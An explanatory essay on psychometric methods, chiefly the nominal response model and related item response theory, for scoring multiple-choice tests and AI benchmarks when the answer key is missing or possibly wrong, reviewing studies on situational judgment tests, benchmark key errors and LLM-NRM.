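Identifiability is easier to prove when test-takers fall into classes than when they lie on a continuous scale. Liu and Culpepper (2024), in *Restricted Latent Class Models for Nominal Response Data*, describe each test-taker by a set of hidden yes-or-no attributes, such as whether they have mastered a particular skill. Each combination of attributes forms a class with its own probabilities of choosing each option. The model assumes no order among the options and needs no key.

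The parameters are provably identifiable if each attribute has two items that depend on it alone and any two classes differ in their choices on at least one further item. With a single attribute, three items on which the two classes choose differently are enough.

The number three comes from a theorem about arrays, published by Joseph Kruskal in 1977, that the proof in *Restricted Latent Class Models for Nominal Response Data* uses. The choices on two items form a two-way table, which can usually be split into the contributions of two classes in many ways. A third item turns the table into a three-way array, and the split is unique if the theorem's conditions hold. The proof divides longer tests into three groups of items and treats each group as one large item.

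Liu and Culpepper also prove a weaker result that lets the items depend on several attributes at once. It allows exceptions, but parameter values drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being among them.

The labels of the classes remain arbitrary. With one attribute there are two equivalent arrangements, since "has the skill" and "lacks the skill" can swap places, just as the two ends of the NRM's scale can. With two attributes there are eight arrangements, and with three, 48, because the attributes can also swap with one another. If AI models differ in several abilities, the analyst needs more than one anchor to determine which ability is which and set a direction for each.

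In simulations with 18 four-option items and 1,000 to 10,000 test-takers, the method generally classified more than 70% of attribute profiles correctly. To score its estimates, Liu and Culpepper compared them with the true values under every possible arrangement and kept the closest match. That is reasonable in a simulation, but a researcher with no answer key has no true values to compare with. (The classes here consist of test-takers. Models that treat each question's correct answer as hidden have identifiability conditions of their own.)

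### From a scale to abilities and true answers

A fitted scale with a known direction may still not measure ability. The NRM finds whatever trait best explains which options the same models tend to choose. Suppose 40 questions are far too hard for every model, and the models differ only in how often they default to option A. The NRM would place the models that choose A most often at one end of the scale and give A an extreme slope on every question. The scale could fit the data very well and still contain no information about what the models know.

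Fei and colleagues warn that a plain NRM can absorb such preferences into its ability estimates. Their extended model estimates the preferences separately, but it uses the answer key to model guessing. Similarities within a model family could also be mistaken for ability. Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against the average probability of the correct answer on questions about government and politics, and found that models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. If two families dominate a collection, the resulting scale might mostly separate one family from the other.

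Several anchors can help detect this. In the example with option A, an anchor whose correct answer is A would indicate one direction, and most anchors with other correct answers would indicate the opposite one. If the scale were unrelated to ability and each anchor independently had an even chance of indicating either direction, at least nine out of ten anchors would agree only 2% of the time. Wide agreement is therefore good evidence that the scale is related to correctness on questions like the anchors. If the anchors are much easier than the unsolved questions, agreement does not show that the same ability matters for both.

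Even when the scale does measure ability, the option with the highest slope may be false. Some option nearly always has the highest estimated slope, including on questions with two correct options or none. Strong models can also share a misconception that weaker models lack, and the slope is then highest for a wrong answer.

A large collection of models doesn't remove this problem. Takayama and Shimizu used the answer key to analyze about 6,500 models' answers to MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. They estimated zero discrimination for only 5 of the 193 questions on government and politics, but for 121 of the 270 on high school mathematics and 58 of the 100 on college mathematics. On a question with zero discrimination, stronger models are no more likely than weaker ones to choose the correct answer, so any option whose slope stands out is either a distractor or stands out only because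 of sampling error.

Most of these models were older, and the tests recorded their immediate choice of an option, without written reasoning. Current models that work through the problems would probably separate much better on the same questions. But Takayama and Shimizu's results suggest that the mathematics questions were hard for the models they analyzed, and questions without a gold label are often hard for the best models available. Choosing the option with the highest slope is therefore likely to be least reliable on the questions where people most need an answer.

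## How have tests without an agreed key been scored with these models?

Psychologists often have to score tests that have no agreed key. The closest human parallel to an AI benchmark without a key is the situational judgment test, which describes a situation and asks the test-taker to choose among several responses. In an example from the National Academies Press, a tired group has yet to put up its tent, and one option is to sympathize but insist that the tent goes up before anyone goes to bed. De Leng, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2016), who compared 28 ways of scoring such a test for medical school selection, point out that it has no objectively correct answers. *A Comparison of Scoring Strategies for Operational Situational Judgment Tests* found that different scoring methods could rank the same candidates very differently.

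### Experts, popular answers and consensus

Guo and colleagues studied a situational judgment test designed to predict how well students would do in college, academically and otherwise. It has 36 items. On each, students picked the response they judged most likely and the one they judged least likely. The data came from 5,564 students. This table shows how four scoring rules credit a student's "most likely" choice on item 28:

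| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students choosing it | 12% | 4% | 14% | 70% |
| Expert score | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Popularity score | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Consensus score | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Slope score | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Expert scoring gives a point for an option that experts consider most likely and takes one away for an option they consider least likely. Popularity scoring applies the same rule to students' choices. For example, if most students pick option D as most likely and option B as least likely, D earns a point and B loses one. Consensus scoring gives each option a score equal to the proportion of students who chose it. Slope scoring ranks the options by their slopes in the nominal response model (NRM).

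Guo and colleagues measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates it from how closely the items agree. Alpha was 0.74 with the expert key, 0.73 with popularity scoring and 0.79 with consensus scoring, so using the students' answers instead of the experts' lowered alpha by at most 0.01. Guo and colleagues still preferred a good expert key, because under the other two rules a student's score depends on who else took the test.

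### How option curves exposed a doubtful key

Guo and colleagues checked the expert key by plotting the share of students who chose each option at each total score, smoothing the curves with data from students with similar scores. This method requires no item response model. If an option deserves credit, the share of students choosing it should rise with total score.

On item 21, the experts credited both A and C as the most likely response, but 95% of students chose A and 1% chose C. Those who chose C had an average score of 0.19 per item, against 0.46 for those who chose A, and C's curve fell as scores rose. When asked for the least likely response, 79% of students chose C. Each of them lost a point under the expert key, yet they had a higher average score than the students who chose any other option. Guo and colleagues concluded that C belonged in the key for the least likely response.

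The scores in this check depended partly on the doubtful key. The check still works because the other 35 items outweigh one bad item, but it would fail if the experts had made the same kind of mistake on most of the test.

Guo and colleagues revised the key on a few items, using both the content of the options and the curves, and alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.80. The revised expert key also agreed better with the popular choices. They took this as support for the wisdom of the crowd, but it is weak support because they had used agreement between the scoring methods to decide which keys to revise.

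### Slope scoring

The slope ranks can serve as levels of credit in a generalized partial credit model (GPCM), which needs ordered responses. Guo and colleagues compared this with a plain NRM and with a GPCM that used the revised expert key. The table gives the reliability of the estimated abilities:

| Model | Most likely | Least likely |
|---|---|---|
| NRM | 0.809 | 0.807 |
| GPCM with slope ranks | 0.795 | 0.789 |
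| GPCM with revised expert key | 0.719 | 0.751 |

A test scored with the expert key would need about 24 more items to match the NRM on the "most likely" choices and 14 more on the "least likely" ones, assuming the new items were as good as the existing 36. These increases of 66% and 39% are much larger than the roughly 20% from using distractors on the job applicants' logic test. One likely reason is that the expert key has only three levels of credit, so it often gives two options the same score even though different kinds of students choose them, as with A and C on item 28. Guo and colleagues note that more levels of credit tend to increase reliability in any case.

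Abilities estimated from slope ranks correlated at 0.988 with those from the NRM, for both kinds of choice. Ranks discard the sizes of the gaps between slopes, but that made almost no difference here. Ranks also let the analyst add a student's "most likely" and "least likely" credit into one score, with an alpha of 0.85, whereas the NRM gives each student two separate abilities. However, the combined items can have up to 14 levels, and the software may fail when very few students reach some of them.

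Guo and colleagues don't say how they set the direction of the NRM's scale. The published curves agree with the expert key, so the scale runs in the same direction as the expert scores, but an analyst without an expert key would need another way to choose the direction. Jobmann (2018) criticizes this omission in *An Investigation of Empirical Scoring Methods for Ability Measurement* and suspects that Guo and colleagues fitted the NRM to responses already scored with a key. That seems unlikely, because A and C on item 28 have the same expert score but different slope ranks.

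### When the choice of method matters

The NRM doesn't always improve on simpler methods. Zu and Kyllonen (2020), in *Nominal Response Model Is Useful for Scoring Multiple-Choice Situational Judgment Tests*, applied the model to two tests. On a test of managing emotions, NRM scores were more reliable than scores from seven other methods and correlated more strongly with external measures. On a test of teamwork and collaboration, the methods hardly differed.

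Zu and Kyllonen connect this to how ambiguous the keys were. If one option is clearly best, any sensible method gives it the most credit, so the scores are similar. If several options are defensible, a conventional key credits only one, while the NRM can give them similar credit. If they are right, the NRM would help most on benchmark questions with several reasonable answers, and least on those with a single correct answer that most test-takers find.

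The correlations with external measures are better evidence than the reliability, because they depend on something other than agreement among the items. If most of the inferred key were wrong, the correlations would probably shrink or change sign. But they test the scores as a whole, so they can't show that the key to any particular item is right. Scores might also work differently for different groups of people. Guo, Zu and Kyllonen (Psychological Test and Assessment Modeling, 2019) showed how to check for this in NRM-based scores.

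### Why a reliable score can rest on a wrong key

Cronbach's alpha depends only on the number of items, the variance of the item scores and the variance of the total. Multiplying every item score by −1 changes none of these, so a completely reversed key has the same alpha as the correct one. Changing the key for a few items at random usually lowers alpha, because those items no longer correlate positively with the others. Alpha can therefore help find isolated errors, but it can't detect an error that affects the whole test.

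Popularity scoring can produce this kind of error. Suppose that 30% of test-takers know the answer to a tricky question and two thirds of the rest choose the same tempting wrong answer. That wrong answer gets 47% of the choices and becomes the key, so the people who knew the right answer lose credit. If most items are like this, the strongest test-takers get the lowest scores.

Jobmann measured how often this happens by simulating tests whose correct answers and true abilities were known. The simulated groups had low, medium or high average ability, and the items ranged from easy to difficult. The software for the NRM required her to nominate the best and the worst option on each item before fitting the model. She tried correct nominations, plausible but fallible ones, and random ones. The table gives the correlation between estimated and true ability on items with five options, averaged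 over 10,000 simulated tests in each condition:

| Method | Average | Lowest condition | Highest condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 0.01 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| Consensus | 0.02 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| NRM, correct nominations | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| NRM, plausible nominations | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| NRM, random nominations | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

Popularity and consensus scoring worked very well for able groups on easy items, but they ranked people in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order when weak groups answered difficult items.

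With random nominations, the NRM's average correlation was zero, but the correlations within a condition had a standard deviation of about 0.95. Since a correlation can't go beyond 1 or −1, nearly every simulated test must have produced one close to these limits. The NRM thus put the test-takers in almost exactly the right order or almost exactly the reverse, about equally often. The analyst could not have told which from the fit, because when Jobmann checked whether the scored items still measured a single trait, they passed about equally well with correct, plausible and random nominations.

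She repeated the comparison on 15,992 students' answers to 18 mathematics questions from TIMSS, an international survey of school mathematics and science. Popularity, consensus and the NRM with plausible nominations all recovered the key perfectly, while the NRM with random nominations did not. An analyst can therefore use the NRM without a full key, but needs fairly good judgment about which options are best and worst.

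### Weighting the votes

A more refined form of consensus scoring gives more weight to people who seem to know more. Consensus analysis, a method from anthropology, assumes that a person either knows the answer, with probability $D$, or guesses at random among $L$ options. Two people with competences $D_i$ and $D_j$ then choose the same option with probability

$$m_{ij} = D_iD_j + \frac{1 - D_iD_j}{L}$$

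If two people agree on 55% of four-option items, the product of their competences is 0.4, so their competences could be 0.8 and 0.5. Agreement among many pairs lets the analyst estimate each person's competence without a key. A choice by someone with a competence of 0.8 multiplies the odds in favor of that option by 17, and a choice by someone with 0.5 multiplies them by 5. Two people with 0.5 who choose the same option therefore narrowly outweigh one with 0.8, because together they multiply the odds by 25 rather than 17.

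This method sets its direction by assuming that nobody does worse than guessing, which is false when most people choose a trap answer. In Jobmann's simulations, its average correlations ranged from −0.96 to 0.96 across conditions, like those of the simpler votes.

### Finding wrong keys in AI benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks have a key, and the practical problem is deciding which items to recheck. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for questions with suspicious response patterns and sends them to experts. But a suspicious pattern doesn't always mean the key is wrong. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) also counts an item as bad if it draws on skills the test isn't meant to measure, such as handling an odd answer format.

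Land and Bikel applied item response theory to 114 models' answers to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks consist of factual questions. The other four require choosing the best of two or more responses to a request, so they resemble situational judgment tests.

Their method starts from the existing key. They mark every answer right or wrong and don't use the information about which wrong option a model chose. They then estimate the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which models that match the key elsewhere tend to match it too. Holding those abilities fixed, they fit a four-parameter curve to each item:

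$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $c$ is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and $d$ is the chance that a very strong one does. Land and Bikel fit the curve once with $d = 1$, which makes the chance of matching the key rise with ability, and once with $d = 0$, which makes it fall. They treat an item as suspect if the falling curve fits better, and rank suspect items for review by the difference in average log-likelihood per model between the two fits.

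Suppose half the models are weak and match the key 50% of the time, while the other half are strong and match it 10% of the time. A rising curve fits best when it is nearly flat at 30%, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.61. A falling curve can fit both groups, which raises the average to −0.51. The item's score is then 0.10, above the 0.05 threshold at which Land and Bikel checked items by hand.

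The falling curve fitted better on 874 items, about 5% of those fitted. To check whether these keys were wrong, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for and against each key. It judged that 81% of the flagged items had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys.

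Simpler methods did nearly as well at the top of the list. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models gave answers that differed from the key achieved 91.5% precision in the top 200, compared with 73.5% when all the models were counted. Most of the useful information therefore comes from identifying the strong models and checking where their answers differ from the key.

GPT-5.4 may share the other strong models' mistakes, so it is not an independent judge. Removing it from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out errors common to all of them. The manual review is better evidence for the method, though it excluded GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that only specialists can check.

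One of the errors found is in a question that asks how many apples two neighbors eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key is 150, apparently because its author counted only one apple a day for one of them. The correct answer, 240, is not among the options.

RM-Bench, which pairs a better response with a worse one, accounted for 596 of the 874 suspect items. The method flagged 32% of items in RM-Bench's hardest chat subset, where a very short "better" response is paired with a detailed response containing a flaw. It flagged fewer than 1% of the mathematics questions taken from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks.

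A model can also score well by reproducing wrong keys. On the preference items with suspect keys, Skywork-Reward V2, a reward model (one trained to score responses), matched the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which.

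On GPQA Diamond, the method flagged six of the 165 items. Land and Bikel counted these as false alarms because they assumed the experts' keys were right, but some of the six keys may be wrong. On these items, weak models answered almost at random while strong models converged on a plausible distractor. Right-or-wrong marks look the same whether the strong models have found an error in the key or chosen a tempting wrong answer, so Land and Bikel treat a flag only as grounds for review.

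The method works with fairly few models. Among the 100 most suspicious items, precision was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. An NRM could also flag suspicious items by finding those where the option with the highest slope differs from the key, as in the curves for item 21. It would also show which answer the strong models tend to choose, but it would need more models.

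## Do language models' wrong answers carry usable information about ability?

Land and Bikel's audit marks each answer right or wrong and ignores which wrong option a model chose. In August 2026, Fei and colleagues published LLM-NRM, which uses the choice of wrong option, and presented it as the first application of Bock's nominal response model (NRM) to language models. They fitted it to answers from 189 language models to 31,554 multiple-choice items from 14 benchmarks. Their results are good evidence that wrong answers carry information about ability. But they had the answer key throughout, so the results are much weaker evidence about questions without a gold label.

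The collection suits the NRM unusually well. The items have between two and ten options, and even a ten-option item, which needs 18 parameters, has about ten models per parameter. The models were released between February 2019 and May 2026, so their abilities vary widely. This makes slopes easier to estimate, though it also makes the models easier to rank by any method.

### Probabilities instead of single choices

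A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every possible next token. Fei and colleagues asked each question without worked examples, switched off written reasoning, and recorded the probability of each option letter as the first token of the answer. On the Sun item, they might record 52% for the Sun, 28% for Saturn, 13% for the Earth and 7% for the Moon, where an examiner would record only "the Sun".

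In the NRM, the log odds between two options are a linear function of ability. If the NRM held exactly, the option probabilities from two models of known and different ability would determine all of an item's slopes and intercepts. Estimating them from single choices can take hundreds of models. This difference probably helps explain why item parameters that Fei and colleagues estimated from only five models were useful for predicting other models' answers.

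Takayama and Shimizu use probabilities in a simpler way, in what they call fractional-response IRT. They keep the 2PL but replace the mark of 0 or 1 with $q$, the probability that the language model gives to the correct option. Each answer adds

$$q \log P + (1-q)\log(1-P)$$

to the quantity they maximize, where $P$ is the 2PL's predicted chance of success. When $q$ is 0 or 1, this is the usual log-likelihood. Because $q$ lies between 0 and 1, $q^2$ is never larger than $q$, so the variance of $q$ is never larger than that of a right-or-wrong mark with the same average.

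Probabilities can give much more precise estimates of ability than right-or-wrong marks. Takayama and Shimizu compared records for 22 models that appear on both the Open LLM Leaderboard, which stores probabilities, and HELM, a Stanford evaluation project that stores right-or-wrong marks. With the item parameters held fixed, the typical standard error of ability was 0.13 from the probabilities and 0.50 from the marks. At that ratio, right-or-wrong marking would need about 16 times as many questions to be equally precise.

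But HELM's marks and the leaderboard's probabilities don't measure quite the same thing. A model that gives every correct option a probability of 60% answers every question correctly, but its average $q$ is only 0.6. Ability estimates tended to be higher from the marks than from the probabilities. When Takayama and Shimizu counted each model's most probable option as its answer, the leaderboard's accuracies came much closer to HELM's, although either could still be higher for individual models and subjects. Probabilities therefore mix a model's knowledge with its confidence, and analysts who use them have to separate the two.

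### What LLM-NRM adds to Bock's model

Fei and colleagues keep a slope and an intercept for every option and add parameters for each language model. In the part of their model that depends on ability, the exponent for language model $j$ and option $k$ of item $i$ is

$$u_{jik} = s_j\,(a_{ik}\theta_j + c_{ik} + \delta_{jk})$$

The sharpness $s_j$ makes a language model's probabilities more or less concentrated without changing the order of the options. In the plain NRM, differences in sharpness can easily appear as differences in ability. The intercepts of the Sun item are all zero, so a language model with ability 1 and sharpness 2 has the same probabilities as one with ability 2 and sharpness 1, and both give the Sun 72%. Items with unequal intercepts can help tell the two apart, but only if the fitted response model has a sharpness parameter.

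The position term $\delta_{jk}$ represents a model's tendency to favor the option in position $k$ (A, B, C and so on) regardless of its content. Researchers can also deal with this tendency by asking each question several times with the options in different orders. Fei and colleagues estimate it from a single order, which requires fewer runs.

The last addition is a fallback for items that are too hard. A weight between 0 and 1 determines how far a model's answer depends on guessing habits instead of on the item:

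$$G_{ji} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_0 + \kappa(\theta_j - \tilde b_i)}}$$

Here $\tilde b_i$ is an index of item $i$'s difficulty, and $w_0$ and $\kappa \ge 0$ are the same for all models and items. The final exponent is $(1-G_{ji})\,u_{jik} + G_{ji}\,\rho_{jk}$, where $\rho_{jk}$ describes which positions model $j$ favors when it guesses.

The fallback corrects the plain NRM's least plausible prediction, that a language model at θ = −2 has only a 1.3% chance of choosing the Sun. If $w_0 = 0$, $\kappa = 1$, the sharpness is 1 and the language model has no position preferences, the fallback weight at that ability is 0.94. The chance of choosing the Sun then rises to 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

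The answer key enters the model through the difficulty index:

$$\tilde b_i = \frac{\log \sum_{k \neq g} e^{c_{ik}} - c_{ig}}{a_{ig} - \bar a_w}$$

In this formula, $g$ is the keyed option and $\bar a_w$ is the average slope of the other options, weighted by their popularity at θ = 0. The index approximates the ability at which a model has an even chance of choosing the keyed option. For the Sun item it is 0.82, fairly close to the true value of 0.93. The index would be 2.06 if the answer sheet listed Saturn as correct, and −0.82 if it listed the Moon. Calculating the index requires a key, and a wrong key also changes the predicted amount of guessing.

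### A constant that the ability part can't determine

The formula for $u_{jik}$ has an ambiguity that the constraints in the paper don't remove. For any positive number $\lambda$,

$$\lambda s_j\left(\frac{a_{ik}}{\lambda}\theta_j + \frac{c_{ik}}{\lambda} + \frac{\delta_{jk}}{\lambda}\right) = s_j\,(a_{ik}\theta_j + c_{ik} + \delta_{jk})$$

Multiplying every sharpness by $\lambda$ and dividing all slopes, intercepts and position terms by $\lambda$ therefore leaves the ability-driven part unchanged. Slopes that sum to zero still do, and the normal prior applies only to the abilities, which stay the same. In the full model, only the fallback can determine $\lambda$, because the difficulty index changes with the slopes and intercepts. Without the fallback, the likelihood and the stated constraints leave $\lambda$ undetermined. Setting the average log sharpness to zero would be a simple fix.

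This doesn't affect the ranking of the models, but it means that a sharpness of 2 can be interpreted only relative to other models' sharpness. It can also affect calculations of information that use the slopes but leave out the sharpness. For example, halving the Sun item's slopes and doubling every sharpness gives the same predicted answers, but the calculated gain from recording the distractor at θ = 2 rises from 35% to 53%.

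### Predicting answers that the model had not seen

Fei and colleagues tested the model by hiding a fifth of the answers at a time, fitting it to the rest and predicting the hidden ones. For each hidden answer, the fit still included the same language model's answers to other items and other language models' answers to the same item. The table gives the share of correct predictions. The four-parameter model (4PL) predicts only whether an answer is right, so for the last column they divided its wrong answers among the distractors in fixed proportions for each item.

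| Model | Right or wrong | Option |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-NRM | 84.0% | 70.7% |
| LLM-NRM without fallback | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| LLM-NRM without sharpness | 83.8% | 70.4% |
| LLM-NRM without position terms | 83.8% | 70.6% |
| Plain NRM, fitted to single choices | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| Plain NRM, fitted to probabilities | 81.6% | 65.7% |
| 4PL | 82.3% | 64.3% |

The plain NRM fitted to single choices was slightly worse than the 4PL at predicting whether an answer was right, but almost three percentage points better at predicting the chosen option. The gain must have come from the distractors, whose relative popularity depends on ability in the NRM but is fixed in the 4PL's predictions.

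Removing any one of the three additions lowers performance by at most 0.3 points, while removing all three lowers it by five. The additions therefore seem largely to substitute for one another. For example, the guessing habits $\rho_{jk}$ can represent some of a model's position preferences if the position terms are missing. The good predictions don't show that each parameter measures what its name suggests.

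### How much information the wrong answers add

Fei and colleagues calculated from the fitted slopes that recording the chosen option gives 101% more Fisher information about ability than marking the answer right or wrong. That figure is an average over items and abilities, and the gain was positive on all 14 benchmarks. If the calculation is right, recording the option is like having twice as many items and cuts the standard error by about 29%.

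The figure is probably too high for many uses. It covers only the nominal-response part of the model, not the fallback, so García-Pérez's objection that the NRM overstates information when test-takers guess still applies. It is also an average over abilities, so it overstates the gain for models that answer nearly every item correctly.

Fei and colleagues also count "informative distractors", which they define as wrong options that are the most likely response at some level of ability. Newer benchmarks tend to have more of them per item. But the definition doesn't match Fisher information well. Choosing Saturn is good evidence of moderate ability, yet Saturn doesn't qualify because the Sun or the Moon is at least as likely at every ability level. In the NRM, the option with the lowest slope always becomes the most likely if ability is low enough, so almost any item could have one such distractor.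 Items with more options also have more chances to contain several.

Fei and colleagues ran a more direct test. They fitted the item parameters to four fifths of the language models, then estimated each remaining model's ability using only the options it chose on the items it got wrong. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all the information, compared with 0.979 for a ranking from right-or-wrong marks alone.

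These correlations compare LLM-NRM's estimates with one another, so they measure consistency, not validity. The 0.979 correlation shows that the distractors changed the overall ranking very little. With more than 31,000 items, right-or-wrong marks already separate such different models well.

Knowing which items a model got wrong itself gives information about its ability. Suppose one model's only recorded error is choosing Saturn on the Sun item, and another's is choosing the matching option on a version of the item that is four units harder. Under the ordinary NRM, their most likely abilities are 0.7 and 4.7, even though the two options have the same slope. Part of the 0.943 may therefore come from which items each model missed, unless the estimate corrects for the selection of wrong answers. Selecting the wrong answers also requires an answer key.

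Fei and colleagues also tried short tests made of the most informative items. With 41 items, about one in 770, the ranking of new models had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from the full collection, so the two rankings agreed on the order of about 92% of pairs of models. An existing method based on right-or-wrong marks needed several hundred items to become competitive. Fei and colleagues selected their items with a model that had used an answer key, but an analyst using an NRM without a fallback could select items by their total information without a key.

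### Agreement with human preferences

To check the ability scale against something other than multiple-choice tests, Fei and colleagues compared it with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses to the same request. They used July 2026 ratings for 48 models. The last column gives the rank correlation with these ratings.

| Score | Where the score uses the key | Correlation |
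|---|---|---|
| LLM-NRM | In the fallback | 0.920 |
| 4PL | To mark every answer | 0.885 |
| Raw accuracy | To mark every answer | 0.866 |
| Plain NRM, single choices | Not in the likelihood | 0.831 |
| Plain NRM, probabilities | Not in the likelihood | 0.766 |

LLM-NRM's correlation is 0.054 higher than raw accuracy's, and the standard errors of the two correlations are 0.015 and 0.024. The difference looks real, but 48 models are too few to estimate its size precisely. Arena votes depend on style and helpfulness as well as correctness, so a higher correlation with them doesn't necessarily mean a better measure of knowledge.

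The plain NRM's poor result is a reason for caution about using Bock's model unchanged. It did worst when fitted to probabilities. Replacing these with single choices, which removes most of the effect of sharpness, raised the correlation from 0.766 to 0.831. This suggests that differences in confidence had affected the ability estimates. The NRM would underestimate the ability of a knowledgeable language model that spreads its probability over several options, and could overestimate the ability of an overconfident one.

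Even with single choices, the plain NRM agreed less well with Arena than raw accuracy did. Its scale may also reflect position preferences or guessing habits. Fei and colleagues report no Arena correlations for the versions with one addition removed, so it isn't clear which addition improved the ranking most.

### What the results show about missing labels

The plain NRM's likelihood doesn't contain the key, so its correlation of 0.831 is the closest the paper comes to a result without labels. The correlation for raw accuracy, which requires the correct answer to every item, is only 0.035 higher. The version of LLM-NRM without the fallback also leaves the key out of its likelihood, and it predicted hidden choices almost as well as the full model. Both results suggest that an analyst might be able to rank language models fairly well without a key.

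However, they don't test this. A plain NRM fits equally well with its ability scale reversed, and Fei and colleagues don't explain how they chose the direction. In the full LLM-NRM, the answer key helps determine the direction, because the fallback must become less important as ability rises above an item's difficulty. Fei and colleagues also don't report how often the option with the highest slope was the keyed one. That figure would matter most to someone with an unsolved question, who wants the answer and not just a ranking.

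No published study appears to have scored language models with a key-free NRM and checked the results against a hidden key. The closest work differs in its data or its model:

- *HITSnDIFFs* ranks test-takers from their chosen options without a key. Its main tests use simulated answers, including some generated from Bock's model, and its examples concern students and crowd workers.
- Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, treat the correct labels as hidden and estimate them together with the annotators' abilities. They start from the majority vote to avoid a reversed solution. Their simplest model divides wrong answers equally among the other labels. A more flexible one lets each annotator confuse particular labels, but this assumes that a label means the same thing on every item, which isn't true of options A to D.
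- Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, applies item response theory to language models without gold labels. The scores come from another language model, which judges whether two responses came from the same system, and not from chosen options.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on the data that Fei and colleagues already have by removing the fallback, hiding the key, choosing the direction with a few anchor items, and then checking both the ranking and the highest-slope options against the hidden key. Even a good result would come from benchmarks on which many of the models know the answers, so it would be weaker evidence about questions that nearly all of them get wrong.

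### Reasoning, labels and presentation

Fei and colleagues measure what a model answers immediately. The strongest current models usually reason before they answer, and Takayama and Shimizu point out that the probability of the correct option is then no longer available directly from the next token. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, and others reveal them only for the 20 most probable tokens. Fei and colleagues gave any option missing from that list a probability of zero, which may make those models look slightly sharper than they are.

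*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) let reasoning models write up to 512 tokens before giving a final answer, then read the probabilities at the position of the answer letter. By then a model has often already stated its conclusion, so nearly all the probability may fall on one letter. Running the model many times and counting its final answers would better show which distractors its reasoning leads to, but would take much more compute.

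Results also depend on how researchers present and score the options. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, studied this with the latent space item response model (LSIRM). It places language models and items on a map and gives the log-odds of a correct answer as

$$\theta_m + \beta_i - \text{distance}(m, i)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the overall performance of model $m$ and $\beta_i$ is the easiness of item $i$. Two models with the same overall performance can therefore do well on different items.

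They fitted LSIRM to 1,348 models' marks on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Items with the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", often ended up close together on the map. On a task called Web of Lies, a model named BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 items with the answer "No" wrong. Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the opposite. Both were about 50% accurate, and neither result is much evidence of how well the model reasons. Enough models like these could distort a key-free NRM's scale, just as models that default to option A could.

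In a separate experiment with 18 models and 2,399 items from four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues used the same prompt but scored each option in two ways, by the probability of its letter, as Fei and colleagues do, and by the probability of its full text. Items with the same correct letter clustered more strongly under letter scoring. Without the weakest model, the difference was 0.063 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095) on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect clustering.

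They also reassigned the letters but kept the options' wording and order the same. Models chose the same option 57% of the time and the same letter 19% of the time. An option's content or position therefore mattered more than its letter, but 43% of the choices changed when they should not have. Any slope estimated from one arrangement of letters partly reflects that arrangement.

Correcting for such preferences can change rankings a lot. On BIG-Bench Hard, a version of Phi-3 Mini and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model differed by only 14 correct answers. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated contribution of each model's answer preferences, Phi fell from 396th to 814th and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. But the correction doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. In the smaller experiment, again without the weakest model, the rankings from letter scoring and text scoring had a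 correlation of 0.98, and adjusting the letter scores for letter preferences reduced this to 0.88. LLM-NRM's position terms are a similar kind of correction, so researchers should check them by reordering the options.

### Models and people choose different distractors

Educational tests often come with data on how many students chose each distractor. An analyst could estimate slopes from students' answers and use them to score language models if the models made the same mistakes as students, but the evidence that they do is weak.

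Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, compared models' option probabilities with students' choices on 3,202 four-option questions. When they scored option letters, the correlation among the distractors was between 0.28 and 0.37, and models that answered wrongly chose the students' most popular distractor 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among three. When they scored the text of the options, that rate fell to between 39% and 44%.

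Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, found even less similarity. They tested 18 models on about 1,050 questions from American school tests and Cambridge English exams. They averaged each model's probabilities over four orders of the options and adjusted its overall confidence to match the students' answers as closely as possible. Even so, only a few very large models clearly beat a baseline that gave every distractor the same probability, and they did so on only one set of reading questions. The two studies are compatible, because a correlation of about 0.3 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

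Model size made little difference to which distractors the models chose in the study by Liu and colleagues. When wrong, the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) chose the students' most popular distractor 52% of the time, and the largest (72 billion) chose it 59% of the time. Both chose the least popular one about 16% of the time. These results can be consistent with the finding that distractor choices reveal ability, because abler models may move toward the students' favorite on some items and away from it on others, and these changes would cancel out in the average. The slopes that Fei and colleagues estimate for each item can detect such changes. Slopes estimated from students' answers are unlikely to match those for language models, so an analyst without an answer key would have to estimate slopes from the models' own answers.

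## What happens when models make the same mistake?

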